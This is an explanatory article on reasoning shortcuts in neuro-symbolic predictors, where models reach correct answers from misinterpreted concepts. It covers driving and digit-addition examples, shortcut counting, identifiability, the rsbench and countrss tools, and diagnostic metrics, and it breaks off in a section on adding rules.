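# Reducing and revealing reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models: what each method achieves and where it fails

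## How a model gets right answers from wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. One family of such systems, the neuro-symbolic predictor, works in two stages. First, a neural network called the concept extractor maps an input like a camera image to probabilities over named concepts, such as whether there is a pedestrian or whether the light is red. Then an inference layer produces an answer by applying rules to those concepts, which people supply in advance as a logical formula. These systems are appealing because a person can inspect the concepts and follow the rules to the answer, which an ordinary neural network does not allow.

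Developers usually train these predictors on inputs paired with answers. They rarely have labels for the concepts, since someone would have to annotate every image, so training can only push the extractor towards concept values that produce the right answers. Often more than one set of values does. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a predictor gives right answers that obey the rules, but its concepts mean something other than their names. Researchers had encountered isolated cases since at least 2018. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first in-depth analysis, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and the known remedies at length.

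### A driving rule and four ways to apply it

The standard illustration comes from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam scenes that Xu and colleagues published in 2020. The full version has four possible actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and describes each scene with 21 yes-or-no concepts. A simplified version keeps three concepts, namely green light, red light and pedestrian, and one rule: the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. In symbols,

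$$\mathsf{K} = (C_{\text{ped}} \lor C_{\text{red}}) \Leftrightarrow (Y = \text{stop}).$$

Suppose the extractor gives a frame a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If it predicts the two independently, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

Four designs recur in work on shortcuts. Probabilistic logic, whose best-known implementation is the programming language DeepProbLog, adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply an answer and takes the sum as the probability of that answer. The Semantic Loss uses the rules as a training penalty on a network that outputs concepts and answer side by side, and drops the rules once training ends. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 (fuzzy logic) and train the extractor to make the rules as true as possible.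 Abductive Learning starts from the known answer and finds, among the concept combinations the rules allow for it, the one closest to the extractor's current prediction. It then trains the extractor on that combination as though it were a label.

For probabilistic logic, when each concept combination implies exactly one answer, the probability of answer $\mathbf{y}$ for input $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_{\mathbf{c} \in S(\mathbf{y})} p(\mathbf{c} \mid \mathbf{x}),$$

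where $S(\mathbf{y})$ is the set of concept combinations that imply $\mathbf{y}$ under the rules. Training raises the logarithm of this quantity for the correct answers. The sum runs over every combination that yields the answer, and the formula contains no term that prefers the true combination to the rest.

### How the driving shortcut arises

Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian and no red light, and its label is "stop". One extractor gives pedestrian a probability of 0.99 and red light 0.01, while another swaps the two values. Both give "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9901, so they have the same training loss, and gradient descent does not favour the right reading over the wrong one.

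The same goes for the whole dataset. Here is an extractor that reports a red light whenever it sees either hazard and never reports a pedestrian:

| True scene | Correct answer | Predicted concepts | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| no pedestrian, no red light | go | no pedestrian, no red light | go |
| no pedestrian, red light | stop | no pedestrian, red light | stop |
| pedestrian, no red light | stop | no pedestrian, red light | stop |
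| pedestrian, red light | stop | no pedestrian, red light | stop |

The table covers every case that the rule distinguishes, so collecting more frames cannot expose the fault. In the better-known kind of shortcut in machine learning, a classifier relies on a watermark or background that happens to correlate with the label, and cleaner or more varied data can often break the correlation. But a reasoning shortcut can survive exhaustive, noise-free data because the rule leaves the concepts ambiguous. With "or", the label is the same whichever of the two concepts is on.

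The formal definition in the 2023 analysis follows this line. A shortcut is a concept extractor that attains the maximum likelihood on the training answers and yet does not match the true distribution of concepts. An extractor with bad concepts *and* bad answers does not qualify, since ordinary training or more examples could in principle repair it. (Research on multi-hop question answering uses the same term for something else, namely a language model that answers a question by matching keywords instead of combining the facts it needs.)

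The intended concepts are also an optimum, so training could find them instead of a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 on two small tasks whose training data contained every possible combination of concepts. In one, the answer was the parity of three bits, and the extractor received the bits themselves, so perception errors were impossible. In the other, the answer was the sum of two handwritten digits. For each of three designs, they collected 30 runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly, then inspected the concepts. Every run on parity had learned a shortcut. On addition, the rates were 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. All these extractors processed the whole input at once, which greatly affects the count below.

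On the full BDD-OIA task, DeepProbLog reached an F1 score of 71.4 on the driving actions (F1 runs to 100 and balances missed detections against false ones) but only 39.4 on the 21 concepts. Shortcuts don't explain the whole shortfall, because an extractor that the same researchers trained directly on concept labels still reached only 60.3, so some of these concepts are hard to recognise or badly annotated. The gap of about 21 points between the two concept scores seems to come from training on answers alone.

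### What a shortcut damages and what it leaves intact

By definition, a shortcut leaves answers accurate on data like the training data. It also preserves whatever compliance with the rules the model's design guarantees. DeepProbLog and Abductive Learning use the rules to derive the answer from the concepts, so answer and concepts always agree. The Semantic Loss doesn't guarantee this on new inputs, with or without a shortcut, and Logic Tensor Networks fall in between. Shortcuts are therefore acceptable in an application that needs only accurate, rule-abiding answers, under the same rules and on the same sort of data, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in the overview.

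But "compliance" here means that the answer agrees with the *predicted* concepts, which is weaker than agreement with what is actually on the road. The difference matters when someone reuses the extractor under new rules. For example, the extractor in the table could be used in an autonomous ambulance whose rules permit it to cross red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps out during an emergency and the extractor reports a red light, the inference layer correctly concludes that the ambulance may proceed, and the ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though it has followed its rules.

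Reusing the predictor can also spread the error. If developers fine-tune it on a task that adds stop signs and a rule that a stop sign means stop, the extractor may equate stop signs with its "red light" concept, which it had already learned incorrectly.

Wrong concepts also lead to wrong explanations, even if the rules never change. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the predictor's explanation is a red light that is not there. The answer is right, so a user has no obvious reason for doubt, and anyone who uses the explanation to debug or correct the model will look at the wrong concept.

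Reasoning shortcuts can also undermine formal verification. An engineer may want to prove that a driving model always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. Stating this property requires a definition of "pedestrian", which in neuro-symbolic verification comes from a trained concept extractor. The extractor in the table never reports a pedestrian, so the property "if there is a pedestrian, the vehicle stops" holds for any vehicle, because its condition is never true. The proof succeeds but does not show that the vehicle stops for real pedestrians.

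Part of the danger is that a concept's name doesn't determine what the model learns it to mean. In ordinary logic programming, whoever writes `pedestrian` in a rule also decides what makes it true. A predictor learns the meaning separately, and the name is an arbitrary tag during training. For example, a program for adding two digits might reserve ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right, but a trained model can use the left digit's symbols for the right digit and vice versa.

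### Two sums with sixty readings

A toy version of MNIST-Add makes it possible to list every reading by hand. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, and in MNIST-Add a model learns from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. The concepts are the two digits and the rule is ordinary addition. In the toy version the training set has just two examples:

- images of a 4 and a 5, with the answer 9;
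- images of a 3 and a 2, with the answer 5.

One extractor assigns each image a value from 0 to 9 separately, so the task is to choose a value for each of four digit shapes.

The values assigned to the images of 4 and 5 must add up to 9. There are 10 ways to do this, since the 4 can take any value from 0 to 9 and the 5 must take the remainder. The values assigned to the images of 3 and 2 must add up to 5, which can be done in only 6 ways because the 3 can only take values from 0 to 5. No digit shape occurs in both examples, so the choices do not constrain each other, and 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit the training answers. One of these is the intended reading, and the other 59 are shortcuts.

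| Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 | Image of 5 | Sums | Kind of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9, 3 + 2 = 5 | intended |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 + 6 = 9, 1 + 4 = 5 | all four digits wrong |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 + 4 = 9, 2 + 3 = 5 | digits swapped within each pair |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 + 4 = 9, 1 + 4 = 5 | images of 2 and 5 merged into one value |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9, 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 and 3 right, 4 and 5 wrong |

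Of the 59 readings, 45 assign the wrong value to all four digits, and the other 14 get one pair right. These errors lead to wrong sums when the extractor is given a new pair. For images of a 4 and a 3, the all-wrong reading in the table's second row yields 3 + 1 = 4, but the correct sum is 7.

### The shortcut count

The enumeration generalises. Because only the relation between true and predicted concepts matters, the theory sets the images aside and works with the concept remapping, the function $\alpha$ from true concept values to predicted ones. (Formally, $\alpha(\mathbf{g})$ is the extractor's output averaged over all inputs whose true concepts are $\mathbf{g}$.) The intended remapping is the identity. Write $\beta^*$ for the function by which the rules turn a concept combination into an answer, and $\mathrm{supp}(\mathbf{G})$ for the support, the set of true concept combinations that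 occur in the training data. The number of deterministic shortcuts, which send each true combination to one predicted combination with certainty, is then

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{\mathbf{g} \in \mathrm{supp}(\mathbf{G})} \beta^*(\alpha(\mathbf{g})) = \beta^*(\mathbf{g}) \Big\} - 1,$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every deterministic remapping that the extractor is able to learn, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in braces holds and for 0 otherwise. In words: go through the learnable remappings one at a time, keep each one that produces the right answer on every combination in the training data, and subtract 1 for the identity. In the toy task, counting values only for the four digits that occur, this gives 60 − 1 = 59.

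The formula in the 2023 analysis lacks the "− 1", so it counts the intended reading along with the shortcuts. With the subtraction, any value above zero means the task admits shortcuts.

The formula is the same whichever of the four designs applies the rules. The designs treat uncertain concepts differently, but they give the same answer when the extractor puts all its probability on a single combination. A deterministic shortcut for one design is therefore a shortcut for all of them, so switching from DeepProbLog to Logic Tensor Networks will not remove any.

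The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the support, the training objective and the family of learnable extractors, and nearly every method for preventing shortcuts changes at least one of these.

The rules affect the number of shortcuts by determining how many concept combinations share an answer. The driving rule mentions two concepts. With complete data and an unrestricted extractor, the only combination that gives "go" must map to itself. Three combinations give "stop", and each can map to any of the three, which makes 3³ = 27 readings, 26 of them shortcuts. If the rule were instead $Y = 2C_1 + C_2$, each of the four combinations would have its own answer, and only the intended reading would remain. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) shows that, in general, an answer shared by $M$ combinations multiplies the number of readings by $M^M$. Putting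 the green light back into the driving example, where the rule ignores it, gives two combinations for "go" and six for "stop", which raises the number of readings from 27 to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624.

The support determines how many constraints a remapping must satisfy. If the toy task gains a third example, two images of a 5 with the answer 10, an extractor that reads each image alone must give the 5 its true value. This also fixes the value of the 4, leaving only the six possible readings of the 3 and the 2.

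That last step depended on which extractors the model can learn. An extractor that takes in both images at once can treat a 5 beside another 5 differently from a 5 beside a 4. It can map the double 5 to any of the nine digit pairs that add up to 10 without restricting how it reads the other examples, which gives 10 × 6 × 9 = 540 readings. The extra example therefore rules out no readings for this extractor, but it removes nine tenths of them for the one that reads images separately.

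The condition inside the braces depends on the training objective and determines which remappings count as optimal. In the toy task, 24 of the 60 readings merge two digit shapes into one value, like the reading in the table that gives both the 2 and the 5 the value 4. All 24 produce correct sums, but they would not be optimal under an objective that also penalises merging.

For anything bigger than a toy problem, people count shortcuts with software. In related work, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces them to symmetries in the rules. The number of shortcuts does not give the probability that training fails. With 59 shortcuts and one intended reading, training does not necessarily fail 59 times in 60, because gradient descent does not choose among optima uniformly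 at random.

### Mixed shortcuts and the identifiability theorem

The count covers only deterministic remappings, but an extractor can also spread probability over several concept combinations that all give the right answer. This is called a mixed shortcut. For example, when shown a pedestrian, the extractor might put half its probability on "pedestrian, no red light" and half on "no pedestrian, red light". Both combinations imply "stop", so the answer is still "stop" with probability 1.

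For probabilistic logic and the Semantic Loss, any weighted average of deterministic optima is also an optimum. A task with two or more deterministic optima therefore has infinitely many mixed shortcuts, though some extractors cannot represent every such average. If each input determines its concepts and each combination of concepts determines one answer, every optimum is a weighted average of deterministic ones. If the rules leave the answer partly to chance, some optima may not be weighted averages of deterministic ones.

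Eliminating all deterministic shortcuts also eliminates the mixed ones only for some inference layers. Suppose a layer picks the most likely concept combination and outputs its answer with full confidence. An extractor that puts 0.6 probability on the correct combination and 0.4 on one that implies a different answer would incur no penalty with this layer. Its concepts would be wrong 40% of the time and its answers would always be right, even if the task had no deterministic shortcuts.

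The condition that excludes such layers goes by the name of extremality. Take any two concept combinations $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{c}'$ whose most likely answers differ, and any weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Write $\beta(\cdot)_{\mathbf{y}}$ for the probability that the inference layer gives to answer $\mathbf{y}$. Extremality requires that

$$\max_{\mathbf{y}} \beta\big(\lambda \mathbf{c} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{c}'\big)_{\mathbf{y}} < \max\Big( \max_{\mathbf{y}} \beta(\mathbf{c})_{\mathbf{y}},\; \max_{\mathbf{y}} \beta(\mathbf{c}')_{\mathbf{y}} \Big),$$

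where $\lambda \mathbf{c} + (1-\lambda)\mathbf{c}'$ stands for probability $\lambda$ on $\mathbf{c}$ and the rest on $\mathbf{c}'$. Hedging between combinations that disagree about the answer must cost some confidence in the answer. In digit addition, (0, 1) gives 1 and (0, 2) gives 2. An even mixture under probabilistic logic gives each sum a probability of 0.5, well short of certainty, so the condition holds. It holds for the Semantic Loss as well, and for Logic Tensor Networks that build their fuzzy "and" and "or" from the standard families of operators known as t-norms and t-conorms.

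The identifiability theorem makes three further assumptions. First, the answer depends on the input only through the true concepts, as the rules prescribe. Second, each input determines its true concepts without ambiguity; a frame in which fog hides a pedestrian would violate this. Third, each concept combination implies exactly one answer. Under these assumptions and extremality, if $N = 0$, every predictor that attains the maximum likelihood has the identity as its concept remapping, so it has learned the true concepts and has no shortcut of either sort. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* for a more general setting where the model also learns its rules, and the 2026 overview restates the result for fixed rules.

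The learned remapping can be written as a weighted average of deterministic remappings. In probabilistic logic, the probability of the right answer is then the same weighted average of its probabilities under each deterministic remapping. Since none of these probabilities can exceed 1, their average equals 1 only if every remapping with positive weight gives the right answer with probability 1. Each of these remappings therefore fits all the training answers by itself, so it is either the identity or a deterministic shortcut. When $N = 0$, there are no deterministic shortcuts, so the learned remapping must be the identity.

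Reducing the count is worthwhile because checking a finite quantity settles a question about infinitely many possible extractors. But the theorem describes predictors that fit the answers perfectly in the limit of unlimited data, which real training doesn't reach. It also applies only to scenes in the support of the training distribution. If no training frame shows a pedestrian in front of a green light, a count of zero over the other scenes doesn't determine what the extractor will report when one appears.

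## Checking a task and a trained model for shortcuts

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, a public collection of tasks, data generators and metrics. rsbench includes countrss, a tool that computes the shortcut count before any training. The tool needs the rules and the concept combinations that occur in the training data, but no images or network.

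### Counting readings with a logic solver

countrss represents each candidate remapping as a matrix of zeros and ones. Take the driving rule with two concepts, and describe a scene by four entries in this order: no pedestrian, pedestrian, no red light, red light. A scene with a pedestrian and no red light is then (0, 1, 1, 0). The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

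exchanges the two concepts. Multiplying it by the scene gives (1, 0, 0, 1), which means no pedestrian and a red light, and the rule still yields "stop". countrss turns the requirement that remapped concepts give the right answer on every training example into a propositional formula whose variables are the entries of the matrix. Each solution of the formula is one reading that fits the training answers. Counting readings is therefore an instance of model counting (counting the solutions of a logical formula), for which good solvers already exist.

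Bortolotti and colleagues tried this on two tasks with three bits. In one, the answer is the AND of the bits, and in the other it is their XOR, which is true when an odd number of bits are on.

| Training data | Readings for AND | Readings for XOR |
|---|---|---|
| all eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| one example with the answer "true" | 48 | 192 |
| one example with the answer "false" | 336 | 192 |

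These totals include the intended reading, so the number of shortcuts is one lower in each case.

The counts follow from the remappings that countrss considers. Each remapping pairs every predicted bit with a different true bit, which gives 3! = 6 possible pairings. Each predicted bit can then copy its true bit, flip it, or stay fixed at 0 or at 1, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. With complete data, AND permits only copying, which leaves the 6 pairings. XOR also permits an even number of flips, which can be chosen in 4 ways, so 6 × 4 = 24 remappings remain.

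countrss assumes that the extractor processes each concept separately, so a predicted concept can't depend on two true concepts at once. If the extractor takes in the whole input, the count can be far too low. With complete data, an unrestricted extractor has 7⁷ = 823,543 readings of the AND task and 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 of the XOR task, which reverses the order countrss gives the two tasks. For the driving rule, only the intended reading and the swap fit among the remappings countrss considers. These exclude the extractor from the previous section that reports a red light for either hazard, because its "red light" depends on two true concepts. A camera frame shows the pedestrian and the traffic light in the same image, so a low count for a driving task is weak evidence of safety unless the architecture separates them.

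The count can also be too high. If one network reads the three bits one at a time and each output stays in its place, the pairings disappear, and both tasks have only the intended reading. The count holds for a particular family of extractors, so a developer has to check that the family matches the network.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the solver. With exact counting, a result of 1 proves that the intended reading is the only one in the family that fits the training answers. The identifiability theorem then extends this to mixed shortcuts, provided its assumptions hold. For harder tasks, countrss offers approximate counting. Approximate model counters generally guarantee only that the estimate lies within a chosen factor of the true number, with a chosen probability. An estimate that may be off by a factor of two is too imprecise to distinguish one reading from two, though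 it can distinguish ten from ten million. To check whether any unintended reading fits the training answers, it is better to exclude the intended one and have a solver search for another.

### Searching for a second reading

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino take this approach in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. They treat the label that each network output stands for as the unknown. Suppose a network distinguishes four kinds of image, which should get the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Two rules require the first and last labels to add up to 3, and the middle two to add up to 3 as well. Their procedure has three steps.

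1. Check that the intended reading satisfies every rule. If it doesn't, the rules contain a mistake.
2. Exclude the intended reading from the search.
3. Ask a solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to combinatorial search, for any other assignment that satisfies the rules.

If the solver finds nothing, the task has no shortcuts. Otherwise it returns the shortcuts, seven in the example, and a companion algorithm can add rules until none remain. The procedure is proven correct for one-to-one readings, in which no two outputs share a label.

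They also looked for a condition that would make the search unnecessary. An obvious candidate, which they call discrimination, is that exchanging any two labels always breaks some rule. This condition is necessary, because an exchange that broke no rule would itself be a shortcut. Testing it on the intended reading takes little computation, because ten labels have only 45 pairs.

If two labels can be exchanged without breaking a rule, the task has a shortcut, but checking only such exchanges can miss other shortcuts. Suppose a task has three kinds of image with intended labels 0, 1 and 2, and each label after the first must be one more than the label before it, counting modulo 3 so that 0 follows 2. The intended labels (0, 1, 2) satisfy this rule, but so do (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Exchanging any two labels breaks the rule. For example, (1, 0, 2) fails because 2 should follow 1. The two shortcuts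 change all three labels together, so a test that only looks at pairs cannot find them. A developer who finds no harmless exchange therefore still has to run the search for shortcuts.

No solver is likely to do that search quickly for every set of rules, because deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single shortcut proves that a task has them and is quick to check, but nobody knows a comparably short proof of absence that works for every task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

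Practical tasks may still be manageable. Takemura and colleagues ran their procedure on eight rsbench tasks, stopping each search at 10,000 readings, and every search finished in under a second. The table gives the number of shortcuts they found, first with no restriction on sharing labels and then for one-to-one readings only.

| Task | What the model must work out | Shortcuts, labels may repeat | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
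|---|---|---|---|
| MNLogic (XOR version) | whether exactly one of two handwritten bits is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNAdd-Half | sums of digits from 0 to 4, with few pairs in training | 2 | 0 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| MNMath | results of a system of equations over digits | 4 | 0 |
| Kand-Logic | whether pictures of coloured shapes share a pattern | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
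| CLE4EVR | whether objects in a 3D scene match in properties such as colour and shape | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA | permitted driving actions, from real dashcam frames | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | the same, from rendered traffic scenes | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

A zero in the last column is reassuring only if something in the model enforces one-to-one labels. MNAdd-Half has no one-to-one shortcuts, but ordinary training doesn't stop a network from giving two digit shapes the same value. The network can then read the 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every training sum right.

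The entries for the last four tasks come from simplified versions. For instance, the driving tasks use eight hand-made scenes instead of the full training set, and Kand-Logic has 8 concepts instead of 18. Adding scenes can only remove readings, so the driving counts may be too high. If a few scenes leave only one reading, the full training set does too, which makes small checks worthwhile. Small checks also reduce the work for countrss, which goes through every possible combination of true concepts. The full Kand-Logic task, with 18 concepts of three values each, has about 387 million combinations.

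Listing the readings is more useful than only counting them, because the list shows which concepts are in doubt. In MNAdd-Half, all three readings agree on the digits 0 and 1 and differ on 2, 3 and 4. A developer could then trust the first two and direct any labelling effort to the other three.

### How far an answer narrows down the concepts

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, proposed a much cheaper measure. Knowledge complexity is the average number of concept combinations that an answer rules out, weighted by how often each answer occurs:

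$$\mathrm{KC} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{y}}\Big[\sum_{\mathbf{c}} \mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{c} \text{ and } \mathbf{y} \text{ together violate } \mathsf{K}\}\Big].$$

A high value is good. The maximum is the number of combinations minus one, which a task reaches when every answer that occurs leaves exactly one combination possible.

With the green light included, the driving rule has 8 combinations. "Go" rules out 6 of them and "stop" rules out 2. If the two answers are equally frequent, the knowledge complexity is (6 + 2)/2 = 4, out of a maximum of 7.

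The answer risk is the average of −log *p* over the data, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The concept risk is the same average, but with *p* as the probability of the true concept combination. A theorem shows that if the knowledge complexity is below its maximum and the extractor can represent any mapping from inputs to concepts, then some extractor has zero answer risk and infinite concept risk.

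This is because, below the maximum, at least one answer that occurs in the data leaves two or more combinations possible, as "stop" does here. An extractor can put all its probability on "red light only" whenever the frame shows only a pedestrian, and read everything else correctly. Every correct answer then gets probability 1, so the loss on the answers is −log 1 = 0. But in the frames with only a pedestrian, the true combination gets probability 0, so the loss on the combinations is −log 0, which is infinite.

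Concept risk is infinite whether an extractor is certain and wrong on 1% of frames or on all of them, so an infinite risk can be less serious than it sounds. The theorem proves only that a bad extractor exists, and training may not find it. It also assumes an unrestricted extractor. In MNIST-Add with every pair of digits equally likely, the knowledge complexity is 93.3 out of a maximum of 99, so the theorem applies. Yet when one network reads each digit separately, the task has no shortcuts, as Marconato and colleagues note in the overview. Yang and colleagues obtain finite bounds when they restrict the extractor, and these bounds shrink as knowledge complexity rises. In their experiments, the gap between concept risk and answer risk was also smaller on tasks with higher complexity.

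The measure distinguishes poorly between rules, though. Whenever there are two equally frequent answers and each combination implies one of them, the value is half the number of combinations, regardless of the rule. It is 4 for the driving rule, for the XOR of three bits, and for a stricter driving rule under which the car may go only if the light is also green. Yet their shortcut counts are very different. For an unrestricted extractor with complete data, the three rules have 186,624, 65,536 and 823,543 readings, respectively. The measure does reflect the balance of answers. If 80% of frames have the answer "go", the driving rule's value rises to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2, because "go" is the more informative answer.

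Its main advantage is that anyone can estimate it from answers alone. For eight combinations, the paper's bound implies that 1,000 labelled frames give an estimate within about 0.3 of the true value with 95% probability. That makes it a reasonable first check of a task, but the solver-based checks are better whenever they are feasible.

### Comparing predicted concepts with labels

A model trained on a task that admits shortcuts can still be sound, and the only way to find out is to examine the model after training. The direct method is to label the concepts in a test set and compare those labels with the concepts the model predicts. This takes far fewer labels than training the model on labeled concepts would.

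Plain accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. If 5% of frames contain a pedestrian, an extractor that never reports one is right about pedestrians 95% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting them is 0. For this reason, rsbench reports macro-averaged F1, which gives rare and common values equal weight.

A confusion matrix shows what kind of error the extractor makes. It has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted one, so a perfect extractor fills only the diagonal. If the extractor swaps two values, their counts fall in two mirrored cells off the diagonal. If it merges two values, both rows have their counts in the same column and another column stays empty. Ordinary perception errors tend to be more scattered. A sharper camera or a larger network may help with scattered errors but will not undo a swap.

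rsbench condenses the merging into one number. For a confusion matrix with $m$ values, of which the extractor predicts $p$ at least once, concept collapse is

$$\mathrm{Cls} = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

The extractor that reports a red light for either hazard predicts only two of the four true combinations of pedestrian and red light, so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The extractor that swaps the two concepts predicts all four combinations, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a perfect extractor, even though it mislabels every frame that has exactly one hazard.

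High collapse therefore suggests a shortcut, but a model with low collapse may still have learned one. Noise can also easily distort the measure, because a single stray prediction makes a value count as used. But $p$ depends only on the predictions, so someone who knows which values occur in the test set can compute the collapse without labelling individual images.

Bortolotti and colleagues applied these metrics to five kinds of model on three tasks, with ten training runs each. The table shows the average scores for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and a concept bottleneck model. The concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, then uses a learned linear layer instead of given rules to get answers from them. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 1.

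| Task | Model | F1, answers | F1, concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Network | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Network | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Kand-Logic | Concept bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
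| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Network | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| SDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The first row is a very clear case of reasoning shortcuts. DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but almost none of the digits, and it used only about half of the available digit values. The collapse measure can miss poorly learned concepts, as the Logic Tensor Network on Kand-Logic shows. It had a perfect collapse score of 0.00 but a concept F1 of 0.35.

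Not every low concept score in the table indicates a shortcut. An answer F1 of 0.66 suggests that training partly failed. The concept bottleneck model also can't be compared directly with the other models, because it had some concept labels (100 examples for MNAdd-EvenOdd, 20 for Kand-Logic and about 700 for SDD-OIA). Even with these labels, its concept F1 never got much above 0.6.

The other two models were an ordinary neural network and a network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model. Neither has named concepts inside it, so the researchers extracted concepts afterwards with a separate technique that adds noise. The CLIP-based model scored 0.99 on the answers of Kand-Logic and 0.32 on the concepts, but it is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the extraction technique.

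### Checks that need no concept labels

If nobody has labelled the concepts, a developer can train the same predictor several times from different random starting weights and compare the models' concept predictions. Suppose two models fit the answers but differ on a concept in 40% of frames. At least one of them is wrong in each of those frames, so their error rates on that concept add up to at least 40%, and at least one model is wrong in at least 20% of frames.

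Cross-tabulating the two models' predictions, as in a confusion matrix, helps to find the cause of their disagreement. If one model regularly predicts "pedestrian" where the other predicts "red light", that points to a shortcut. If they differ only on dark or blurry frames, a perception problem is more likely. The comparison doesn't show which model is right in either case, and a majority vote among more models doesn't settle it, because most of them may have learned the same shortcut.

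For the same reason, agreement between separately trained models doesn't show that they avoided a shortcut. Models with the same architecture and training data tend to favour the same solutions. If each run has a 90% chance of ending in one particular shortcut, five independent runs will all end in it 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. In the parity experiment in the previous section, every run learned a shortcut. Two models can also agree because both have learned the same mixed shortcut and are uncertain in the same way.

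The theory does support disagreement as a measure, but among *all* the readings that fit the rules and data. In *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning* (2025), He and Li show that a task is learnable if and only if the constraints derived from it have a single solution. When there are several, the expected concept error in the limit of unlimited data depends on how much the solutions disagree. A handful of trained models contains only the solutions that gradient descent happened to reach, so the list from a solver is better evidence where one is available. (Some methods train the members of an ensemble to disagree, which makes the comparison more informative.)

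Users can also change the rules and check whether the model's answers are still right. This requires correct answers under the new rules but no concept labels. rsbench includes data generators for this purpose. The generator for SDD-OIA, a synthetic counterpart to BDD-OIA, picks an answer, then concepts that imply it, and renders a 3D traffic scene containing those concepts. Users can therefore choose which combinations of concepts appear in training and which appear only in the test set, which is impossible with a fixed set of dashcam recordings. They can also build test sets for the arithmetic and logic tasks from combinations that were left out of training.

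Bortolotti and colleagues used SDD-OIA to run the ambulance scenario from the previous section. DeepProbLog's answer F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62, the Logic Tensor Network's from 0.82 to 0.72, and the concept bottleneck model's from 0.60 to 0.45. The ordinary network's fell most, from 0.93 to 0.47, but that network has no explicit rules to exchange, so its drop is not clear evidence about concepts. The CLIP-based model's F1 fell by only 0.09.

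The size of the drop is a poor guide to concept quality. DeepProbLog had slightly better concepts than the Logic Tensor Network on this task (0.49 against 0.46), but its drop was almost twice as large. A new rule exposes only the confusions that affect its answers. If an extractor confuses two obstacles that both still require the ambulance to stop, it will pass this test but may fail under the next set of rules.

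## Changing the rules, the tasks or the training examples

The ambulance test shows that new rules can expose a confusion between concepts. Using such rules from the start of training can prevent the confusion, because any interpretation of the concepts that the model learns has to fit the rules, answers and examples that developers supply.

### Adding rules about the concepts

The most direct remedy is to ask an expert for more rules. In the driving task, an expert might add that the light is never red and green at once:

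$$\neg(C_{\text{red}} \land C_{\text{grn}}).$$

An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights will report both red and green when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green light. The new rule forbids that combination. In probabilistic logic, a forbidden combination adds nothing to the probability of any answer, so the extractor does badly on that frame and is no longer optimal. In every other frame, its output breaks no rule. The new rule therefore makes the extractor distinguish pedestrians from red lights only if the training data contain pedestrians together with green lights.

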